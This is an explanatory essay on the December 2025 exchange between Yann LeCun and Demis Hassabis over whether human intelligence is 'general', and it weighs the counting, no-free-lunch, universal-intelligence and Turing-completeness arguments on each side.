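# Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun's dispute over whether general intelligence exists

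## What LeCun and Hassabis said in December 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for artificial intelligence with broad abilities. Under most definitions, a system is AGI if it matches the range of human cognitive abilities. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known researchers in the field, argued in public over whether the word "general" belongs in the term. LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that the human brain is extremely general and that LeCun had confused two different ideas.

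People who use the term AGI set very different standards for it, and Hassabis's is high. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks an AGI would have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, so it would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture in mathematics as well as settle one, and invent a new theory in physics as well as solve set problems. He has rejected OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's suggestion that AGI is "underdefined", and has complained about attempts to turn it into a marketing term. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also speaks of a "minimal AGI", meaning AI agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks. LeCun objects to the way both versions combine the name "general" with a standard based on human abilities.

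LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He is probably best known for convolutional neural networks, which he first used to read printed and handwritten characters. In December 2025 he was about to leave Meta after twelve years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University. By April 2026 the company had announced that it had raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026).

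Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. At the time of the exchange he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, where he led the development of Google's Gemini models (Fortune, 2026). He still held the post in July 2026, when Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* covered his proposal for governing the most advanced AI models. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since LeCun was starting a company on the premise that the rest of the industry was pursuing the wrong approach, and Hassabis ran one of the laboratories whose declared goal was AGI.

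### An old position

LeCun had held his view of general intelligence for at least six years. He stated it on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2019, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook and the term AGI appeared much less often in business news.

LeCun returned to the point in February 2025, at a conference in Paris on AI, science and society. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the passage. He said that he and his colleagues at Meta disliked the term AGI because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized", which made the name "kind of a misnomer". They preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, which they pronounced like *ami*, the French for "friend". When he left Meta, he used the label as the name of his company.

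LeCun's goal was no more modest under the new label. In the same talk he said an AMI system would need a model of how the world works, learned from sensory input, as well as persistent memory and the ability to plan and reason. He also wanted such systems to be controllable and safe by design, whereas large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, depend on later fine-tuning for their safety. The "world model" is central because it lets a system plan by predicting the results of possible actions and comparing them before choosing one.

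Meta had a working example by June 2025. Its researchers trained V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, on more than a million hours of internet footage, then gave it less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting system could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, although the researchers had collected no data from those arms. This is far from human-level intelligence, but it illustrates the route LeCun had in mind.

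In a May 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. He avoided the term "AGI" but used "human-level AI" for something that researchers could reach by other means.

AI companies also seemed to be splitting over the term. In August 2025, Kenny Easwaran wrote in a comment under the Language Log post that the teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made AGI their target, while those at Anthropic and Meta did not find the concept meaningful. This was one reader's impression, but it fits the sides that LeCun and Hassabis took four months later.

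### The podcast and the clip

On 15 December 2025, the podcast The Information Bottleneck released its interview with LeCun, *EP20* (2025). The podcast titled it "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI", although LeCun wanted to retire the term "AGI". Much of the conversation was about LLMs, and LeCun called the plan to reach superintelligence by training them on ever more data "complete bullshit". According to the episode's description, he considers reaching dog-level intelligence, rather than human-level intelligence, the hardest problem in AI.

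The dispute began when LeCun said, "There is no such thing as general intelligence," as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that the concept made no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is itself highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He cited chess, at which machines far outplay people, as one piece of evidence.

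In the same answer, he said that machines will "absolutely" one day be as good as humans in all the domains where humans are good.

LeCun also described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. That description does not require a mind to be general. He does not think a wish to dominate comes with intelligence, and he called people who forecast that AGI would arrive "in a year or two" "completely delusional".

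On 16 December a one-minute clip of the remarks on general intelligence spread on X. Far more people saw the clip than the full interview, and a minute left little room for a claim that depends on what "general" means. The same week, Hassabis appeared on a podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun* reports that he told Fry Google's newest image model was "getting towards a sort of AGI for imaging", and that merging such models with language models and simulated worlds into one system might produce a candidate for "proto-AGI". An AGI for one kind of task is an odd idea under Hassabis's own strict definition, but even careful speakers use the term loosely in conversation.

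### The posts of 22 December

Hassabis replied to LeCun on X on 22 December, writing that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had used the term "universal intelligence" in 2007 for a measure of how well an agent performs across all computable environments. In Hassabis's view, a mind can fall well short of universal intelligence and still be general. He wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general".

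Hassabis then conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning to solve. Under the theorem, no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. He used "generality" to mean a property of a system's design. He wrote that the architecture of a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)" in the "Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure. He added that human brains and foundation models, which are large, broadly trained networks, "are approximate Turing Machines".

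Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering". Magnus Carlsen, the world's leading player, might not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move, but Hassabis thought it remarkable that he could play so well.

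LeCun replied the same day in a cooler tone, writing that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?* quotes his reply: "I object to the use of 'general' to designate 'human level'." He gave the same reason he had given on the podcast and in Paris, that humans are "extremely specialised".

Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* summarises the rest of LeCun's reply, which went beyond vocabulary. LeCun granted that the human brain is in theory Turing-complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory it could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. But he argued that the brain is highly inefficient at most computational problems once resources are limited, as they always are. He added that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. Within a day, then, Hassabis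 had conceded that real systems specialise and LeCun had conceded that the brain can in principle compute anything, but neither thought his concession lost him the argument.

The best-known reaction came from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, whose company xAI was building models that competed with Google's and Meta's. Also on 22 December, he shared Hassabis's post with the words "Demis is right" but gave no reasons. His endorsement brought the exchange into the financial press, where Benzinga presented it as a dispute over whether AGI is an achievable goal or a misleading label, although a person could believe both.

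### What the headlines got wrong

LeCun answers yes, or nearly yes, to both questions. He thinks the label is misleading, and he makes clear in the podcast that he thinks human-level machines are achievable. Much of the coverage missed this. The Hans India ran its story under the question "Can AI Ever Match Humans?", although the article quotes LeCun saying he was objecting to a use of the word "general". A weaker source, Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, went further and stated in its headline that the two men differed over "Whether AI Can Achieve Human-Level Intelligence".

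The magazine's article shows how the mistake can arise. It describes LeCun's criticism of scaling, the strategy of making models more capable by adding data and computing power, then says Hassabis "pushed back strongly against this view" by accusing LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. But Hassabis was replying to a different claim, the one about human specialisation. A reader who knows only the article would conclude that Hassabis was defending the possibility of human-level AI against someone who denied it.

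LeCun made the confusion easier by applying much the same abuse to several different ideas. In the podcast he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", and he dismissed the plan to reach superintelligence through LLMs in nearly the same words. At Brown University in the spring of 2026, he again used "complete BS", this time for the industry's bet of hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence. Only the first remark is about whether general intelligence exists. The other two are about engineering, and they make sense only if there is a goal that LLMs will fail to reach.

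Reporters also brought timing into the dispute. The Decoder took Hassabis's post as a sign that DeepMind was confident AGI was approaching, and paired it with Legg's statement that month that minimal AGI could arrive as early as 2028. But Hassabis's post was about what an architecture can learn in principle, which has no bearing on dates. He had earlier put the chance of AGI within five years at roughly 50%, according to Benzinga. LeCun's tone suggests he is less optimistic, but he used "delusional" for people who expected AGI in a year or two, which Hassabis was not predicting.

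A month after the exchange, both men were at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where their views sounded closer than they had in the headlines. Fortune reported that each had separately said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis called the systems of January 2026 "nowhere near" AGI. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview at the same meeting, he told Kantrowitz that the problem of getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet".

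Fortune's summary slightly overstates how much they agree. Hassabis rejects LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end. Stellar Moments reports that he is certain LLMs will be a key component of an eventual AGI and unsure only whether other components will be needed. This disagreement is consequential, but it concerns how to build human-level AI rather than the term "AGI". LeCun continued to object to the term, and in February 2026 he and several co-authors proposed replacing AGI with a goal of their own, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence".

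## LeCun's case that human intelligence is specialised

LeCun's argument has three premises. The first is that evolution fitted the human mind to the physical world and to dealing with other people. The second is that people do badly at much else and cannot solve most possible problems at all. The third is that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve. A reader can accept the first premise and still doubt the other two.

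### What evolution prepared people for

Most people would accept that evolution shaped the brain for particular work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, support this with Moravec's paradox: walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and much easier for computers. They argue that the skills people find most natural are the ones their ancestors needed to survive, which need not be simple. LeCun used the same paradox on the podcast. According to The Decoder, he said that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still could not do what any cat can.

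The paradox shows that people judge difficulty badly. It doesn't imply a limit on what they can learn, since people learn calculus even though their ancestors didn't need it to survive.

LeCun used a thought experiment to give a more specific reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye towards the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images. Neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours, which suits a world where adjacent points in a scene usually belong together. If someone cut the nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a random but fixed order, every signal would still arrive, but signals from adjacent points would land far apart, on neurons with no connections to each other. LeCun said that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as a normal one, even if the operation took place in infancy. He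 counted this as specialisation because, in his view, the brain's wiring assumes "the locality of the real world".

The shuffling destroys no information. Anyone with a list of which fibre went where could restore the picture exactly. An artificial network that connects every input to every neuron in its first layer would learn as well from shuffled images as from ordinary ones. If LeCun is right about the outcome, the loss would come entirely from assumptions about the input that are built into the brain's wiring.

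LeCun offered no data for his prediction. The best-known related experiments used ferrets. Neuroscientists diverted fibres from the retinas of newborn ferrets into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023) write in *Against cortical reorganisation* that, in the adult animals, the auditory cortex had developed patches of neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, much like those in the visual cortex, and its internal connections had come to resemble those of the visual cortex.

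In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported on whether such ferrets could see with the rerouted pathway. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains their design. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Next they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced the light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals' ability to detect those lights collapsed. Ferrets could also use the rerouted pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

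This plasticity counts against the idea that each patch of cortex can serve only one sense. But it does not test the effect of scrambling, because the rerouted fibres kept their order. Neighbouring points on the ferrets' retinas still sent signals to neighbouring points in the auditory cortex, where they formed a map of the visual field. In LeCun's patient, the signals would reach the visual cortex as usual, but in a scrambled order.

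Makin and Krakauer also doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They argue that the auditory and visual cortex share a basic architecture and perform similar operations on whatever input arrives, and that cortex cannot take on just any function, regardless of age. If they are right, the ferret results are compatible with LeCun's view, because cortex could accept input from several senses and still depend on neighbouring signals being related.

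Artificial networks provide some evidence on scrambling. Convolutional networks, the kind LeCun is known for, have local wiring like that of the visual cortex. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each column. Adjacent pixels had no special relation to each other, but the networks still learned to make good predictions. This suggests that a learner wired for one kind of input can still learn from another, even if inefficiently. The result does not refute LeCun, because predicting delays is much easier than seeing and he claimed only that scrambled vision would be worse than normal vision.

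### Chess and Go

LeCun's main example of people doing badly outside their evolved range is board games. "Chess. We suck," he said on the podcast. A player has to explore a branching tree of moves and replies, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that people explore it too slowly and have too little memory to keep track of many branches. He thinks Go shows the same weakness. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and LeCun estimates that the best human players would need eight or nine of them against an ideal player.

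Professionals used to think the gap was much smaller. A forum poster in *Code Name* (2026) recalls from memory that Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, said he would be quite sure of beating God with a three-stone handicap and would bet his life on winning with four.

Matches against current programs give a rough check. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which Live in the Future values at about 18 points. Shin had five hours for each game and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. In casual fast games the program FineArt gives professionals two stones and wins about 90% of the time, according to Lantz in *go lives*. Results at larger handicaps in spring 2026 were erratic. The forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?* records human losses with five stones and a win with four, and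 one poster thought the losing side had played below professional standard.

These programs are not ideal players, so the gap between human players and ideal play must be at least as large as the gap between human players and the programs, but nobody knows how much larger. LeCun is probably right that the old professionals were overconfident, but the figure of eight or nine stones is a guess.

Hassabis had marvelled at Magnus Carlsen's play and at the invention of chess itself, but he did not dispute that people play imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues replied in 2026 that Carlsen is not "actually any good at chess" except by human standards. An ordinary programmer can now write software that plays far better, so they think admiration for Carlsen reflects a human-centred bias.

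Goldfeder and colleagues are right that "good at chess" depends on who else is playing. But their reply does not address the point about invention, and it confuses how well a system does a task with how many tasks it can learn. A chess engine can beat Carlsen but do nothing else, so it is more specialised than he is. Poor performance at chess shows that people are slow and forgetful, but to show that they are narrow, LeCun needs tasks that people cannot learn even badly. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which is a fairly weak example because some blind people learn a crude form of it by clicking their tongues.

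### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun's counting argument is meant to show that an enormous number of such tasks exist. It concerns Boolean functions, which are rules that assign one yes-or-no answer to every possible string of input bits.

Two input bits can form four strings: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function gives yes or no for each string, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. One answers yes only when both bits are 1, and another only when the bits differ. Three bits make eight strings and 2^8 = 256 functions, and *n* bits make 2^*n* strings and 2^(2^*n*) functions. With nine bits, the number of functions already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

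LeCun applied this to the eye. If each of the million fibres in an optic nerve is either on or off, recognising a pattern means computing a Boolean function of a million bits, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. The exponent, 2^1,000,000, has more than 300,000 digits. (The transcript of the 2019 interview has "two to the one million", which is the number of input strings rather than the number of functions.)

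The brain's capacity is tiny by comparison. If it has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, then 3.2×10^15 bits describe the whole brain. Each setting of those bits gives at most one function from the eye's signals to a yes or no, so the brain can compute at most 2^(3.2×10^15) functions. LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

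The arithmetic is correct, but the argument works with far fewer than a million bits. A system that can be set to compute any function of *n* bits must have room for 2^*n* separate answers. That is about 2.3×10^15 answers for 51 bits, which is within the brain's limit, and about 4.5×10^15 for 52 bits, which is over it. The same bound therefore rules out covering every function of an image with 52 black-or-white pixels, one bit each, which is only slightly larger than a seven-by-seven grid.

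A computer with 10^24 bits of memory, about 300 million times the amount assumed for the brain, would do little better. It would fail at 80 bits, because 2^80 is about 1.2×10^24, so the extra memory adds only 28 pixels. No physical machine could come anywhere near a million pixels.

The argument therefore applies to everything that computes, not only to humans. It does show that no finite system covers all functions. But if that makes a system specialised, then any future AI will be specialised too, however capable, and the word cannot distinguish people from some more general kind of mind.

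### The no-free-lunch theorem

Counting shows how many functions a system can represent. The no-free-lunch theorem is about learning, and an example with three points and two labels is enough to explain it.

Three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, can be labelled in 2^3 = 8 ways. If a learner finds out that mushrooms A and B are edible and has to guess about C, two labellings remain, one with C edible and one with C poisonous. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives *k*^(*n*−*m*) as the number of functions that fit the data when there are *k* labels and *n* points, of which the learner has seen *m*. In this example, that is 2^(3−2) = 2.

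If all eight possibilities were equally likely at first, the two that remain are also equally likely. A learner will therefore be right about C half the time, whether it guesses that C resembles A and B, guesses the opposite or tosses a coin. This is true whatever labels A and B have, so no learner can do better.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove this for any finite number of points and labels. With two labels, the average error on unseen points is always one half. Their proof relies on the fact that, when every function is equally likely, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. They point out that this assumption is strange, because a learner who held it would think a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

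Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that require a system to handle every computable task. They also argue that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument goes further than Hassabis's concession about finite systems, but it holds only if effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others.

### Patterned and patternless problems

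The main objection to both results is that they count all functions equally, although nearly all functions have no pattern. Researchers measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A string of a million ones has a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Goldblum and colleagues cite a bound showing that at most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

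The problems people meet are mostly of the rare kind that have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on ordinary datasets and could use most of those networks to compress the labels well below the length that random labels would need. Learning systems also seem to be biased towards patterns. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences fell exponentially as their complexity rose, and untrained language models with random settings showed a weaker bias of the same kind. A single learner biased towards simple answers can therefore do well on many unrelated problems, which weakens the idea that each task needs its own share of effort. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should "play no part" in discussions of how to build models.

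Some more modest mathematical results support the same side. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the usual theorem does not hold when the data are known to be concentrated on relatively few possibilities. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat chance if simpler functions are more likely, but they called their result "extremely weak" because the advantage might be very small.

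The objection seriously weakens the counting argument. A patternless function has to be memorised answer by answer, and no learner could work out the answers it had not seen, so failing to learn such a function is not a weakness specific to humans. LeCun needs many problems that do have a pattern, but one that people cannot find.

### Is human generality an illusion?

LeCun thinks that such problems exist and that people dismiss them as noise. In the 2019 interview, he gave the example of a gas. Physicists can measure its pressure and temperature and relate them in a short equation, but those numbers leave out nearly everything about the positions and movements of the molecules. LeCun said people call the remainder entropy. He thought it "very possible" that the molecules move with some strong structure that humans "are just not wired to perceive".

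This would explain why people feel general and would weaken the objection from pattern. If people notice and record only the parts of the world whose patterns they can grasp, their datasets will look simple whatever the rest of the world is like. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a version of this possibility, that some of the simplicity in data comes from how people classify things and choose what to collect. Goldblum and colleagues tested datasets that people had put together, so their results cannot rule out this possibility.

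The gas is still a poor example. Physicists understand fairly well how molecules move and collide. They cannot say where each molecule is because they have not measured it, which is no reason to suspect a pattern that the human mind cannot grasp.

A test could support LeCun's claim but could do little to refute it. Researchers could train a model on part of some data that people regard as noise, then see whether it predicts the rest better than chance. If it did, it would have found a pattern that people had missed. Failure would show very little because, as Goldblum and colleagues note, nobody can verify that a string has high Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can generate digits that look random to anyone who does not have the program, so the data might still contain a pattern that neither people nor the model had found. Even if the model succeeded, Hassabis could reply that people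 had discovered the pattern with a tool they made, much as they invented chess.

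## Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence

Hassabis answered LeCun by distinguishing universal intelligence, a strict standard that people fall short of, from general intelligence, a looser one that they meet. His post explained what he meant by general intelligence but did not define "universal intelligence". He probably meant the measure that Legg and Hutter published in 2007, which is also how Goldfeder and colleagues read the post. Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, lists Legg as the laboratory's Chief AGI Scientist.

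### What universal intelligence measures

Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it could be a maze, a game of chess or a simulated stock market. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. The result, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

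The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect score in the more complex environment therefore adds about a thousandth as much as one in the simpler environment.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to this measure because the theorem weights all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments with simple rules. An agent that is good at finding simple rules therefore scores higher than one that is not.

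The formula gives every agent a score but sets no threshold for intelligence. Hassabis presumably had the highest possible score in mind when he spoke of universal intelligence. Hutter had already described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that achieves this score by considering every program that could be producing its observations. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and no procedure can calculate K(μ) for every environment, so the scale is of little use for testing real systems. Scores also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure "entirely subjective", because a perverse choice of language can give a sensible agent a very low score.

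LeCun gave every Boolean function equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives almost none to the patternless majority. A mind could therefore fail at nearly every function LeCun counted and lose hardly any universal intelligence. Hassabis was right that LeCun held the word "general" to a standard no finite system could meet, but that standard differed from universal intelligence and was harsher on failures at patternless functions.

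### Turing machines

Hassabis argues that generality is a property of a system's architecture, regardless of what the system is good at now. He considers an architecture general if it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also holds that brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines, and concludes that both are general.

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936, modelling it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, its current state and the symbol under the head determine, according to a fixed table, what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

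A very small table is enough to add 1 to a binary number. The head starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank cell, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the one before them to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

Turing also showed that one universal machine can do the work of all the others. It reads another machine's table from its own tape and follows it step by step. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Under this assumption, a Turing-complete system can compute anything computable.

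Some precisely stated problems are not computable. For example, no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Hassabis doubts that this restricts much in practice. In *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, Walczak quotes him as saying on a DeepMind podcast that "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far". If everything in nature is computable, a system that could learn anything computable could learn to model all of it.

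### Computing is not learning

The argument has a gap, because its second premise is about learning and its third is about computing. Conway's Game of Life shows the difference. It is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Mathematicians have proved that the game is Turing-complete, meaning that it can imitate any Turing machine if given a suitable starting pattern. But the game does not learn, because its rules never change and someone has to work out the starting pattern for each computation.

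Hassabis could reply that the computation might itself be a learning program. One such program would try every program in order of length, give each a fixed amount of time, and discard those whose output doesn't match the data. It would eventually find any rule that a program can compute within the time limit. In this sense a Turing-complete system can be a general learner, but the method is too slow to be practical. There are about 10^30 candidate programs of 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years.

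Without a time limit, the claim that one system could learn anything computable is false. Take any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits before it. Now build a sequence by running the program and always writing down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable, because anyone with a copy of the program can generate it, yet the program gets every bit wrong however much data it sees. Legg himself published a version of this proof in 2006, in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

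The proof is only a limited objection to Hassabis's claim. The sequence is constructed so that one particular learner fails to predict it, and another learner could predict it easily. Hassabis was also talking about architectures, and the same architecture could produce both learners. But this defense weakens his claim from one mind that can learn everything to a design that has, for each computable task, some version that can learn it.

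Hassabis also included data as a condition, in brackets. Walczak points out that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could judge Move 37 against Lee Sedol by simulating games, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Nobody can simulate whether a joke will get a laugh or a research programme will prove worthwhile in twenty years. Walczak presents this as a mistake about computability, which seems wrong, because an audience's reaction could be computable even if nobody has the means to compute it. The examples are better evidence that "enough data" may not exist for some of the tasks people care about most.

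### Are brains and foundation models Turing machines?

Neither the human brain nor an AI foundation model is strictly a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. A system with a fixed amount of memory can be in only a finite number of states, so some computations will always be too big for it. A laptop has the same limit, but people still call it a general-purpose computer. Hassabis probably meant "approximate Turing machines" in this sense.

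A laptop's owner can add memory without changing its design, however, by plugging in another disk. A brain cannot grow a new region for a long calculation, so it needs something outside itself to write on. A person with a notebook, which was Turing's starting point, is therefore a better candidate for an approximate Turing machine than a brain alone.

Most foundation models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it can run for any number of steps and the numbers inside it have unlimited precision. No real chip meets the precision condition, because a number with endless digits can store as much information as a Turing machine's endless tape.

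Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, assumed, more realistically, that precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. A transformer that has to answer at once is then quite weak, because the signal passes through a fixed number of layers however hard the question is. If the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, as a person does with paper, its power grows with the number of steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length (as its square or cube, for example), the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

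Later results removed the need for growing precision. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proved that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once, is long enough. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found 2,027 simple rewriting rules that together can carry out any computation, and wrote one prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly. Because the model's context window was limited, they moved it along a text that could grow indefinitely.

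This is good support for Hassabis's premise about foundation models, if the model is given unlimited text or an ever-longer context window. But the proofs concern what a transformer can compute with the right settings or prompt. Researchers chose the settings in the proofs and wrote the prompt for Gemini. None of this shows that training on data would teach a transformer every computable task.

### LeCun's reply about efficiency

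LeCun granted on X that the brain of a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is in theory Turing-complete. But he thought such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems and would do badly when resources were limited, as in chess. The brokerage site Webull summarises his view as that evolved humans are systems "optimized for efficiency in narrow domains". LeCun then repeated the counting argument he had used in 2019.

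LeCun also offered an analogy from his own field. A two-layer neural network passes its inputs to one layer of hidden units and combines their outputs to produce an answer. In theory, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but LeCun wrote that in practice almost every interesting function would need an impossibly large hidden layer, which is why engineers use networks with many layers.

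The theory he referred to is the universal approximation theorem, which has the same condition as Hassabis's claim. UC San Diego's *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* explains that the hidden layer must be free to grow without limit. No fixed number of units is enough for every continuous function.

A shallow logic circuit can need far more gates than a deeper one that computes the same function. Suppose a circuit has to detect whether an odd number of its input bits are 1. If it has only one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, it needs a separate AND gate for every input string with an odd number of ones. For 40 bits, that is about 550 billion gates, more than anyone could build. A deeper circuit can process the bits one at a time, tracking whether the count of ones so far is odd or even, with fewer than 200 simple gates.

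The analogy is good, but it also supports Hassabis. Engineers prefer deep networks because one deep design, at a practical size, works for images, speech, text and protein structures. Some architectures are evidently more general than others in a practical sense, even when they are all universal in theory and all fail on most possible functions.

Two months later, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered Hassabis more directly. They took his "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They denied that LeCun's argument confused this with universal intelligence, because in their view humans "are not capable of either of these things".

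The paper is right that no human comes near the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. Its case against general intelligence is weaker. It argues that with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", but the definition it attributes to Hassabis allows people as much time and memory as they need. To show that people fail to meet that definition, the paper would have to name a computable task that a person could not learn even with unlimited resources. It does call the brain's approximate Turing-completeness "far from an obvious fact", although LeCun treated it as clear in his earlier post. The two statements are compatible only if the paper means a brain on its own and LeCun meant a person with something to write on.

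Elsewhere in the paper they give a better reason to care about limits. For some standard kinds of planning problem, the worst-case work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of extra time would help. Knowing that a system could solve such a problem "given enough time" may therefore be useless. A planner can often avoid this growth by restricting itself to environments with a helpful structure.

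### Unlimited and fixed resources

Hassabis's and LeCun's claims can both be true of the same brain. Hassabis claims that a brain could do any computable task with enough time, memory and data, while LeCun claims that whatever fixed amount of those resources it has, most tasks need more.

Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is an example of a task that most people know how to do but lack the memory to do in their heads. The method taught in schools takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions. At two seconds per step, a careful twelve-year-old with a few sheets of paper could finish in about three hours. Hardly anyone could do it without paper, because they would lose track of the intermediate results, although the nineteenth-century mental calculator Zacharias Dase reportedly multiplied two 100-digit numbers in his head in under nine hours.

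Even with paper, the child could not multiply very long numbers. If each number had a million digits, the school method would take a trillion single-digit multiplications, or more than 60,000 years at the same speed. A laptop can find the answer in under a second. Hassabis could truthfully say that the child's method works for numbers of any length, and LeCun could reply, also truthfully, that the child would never finish a multiplication this long.

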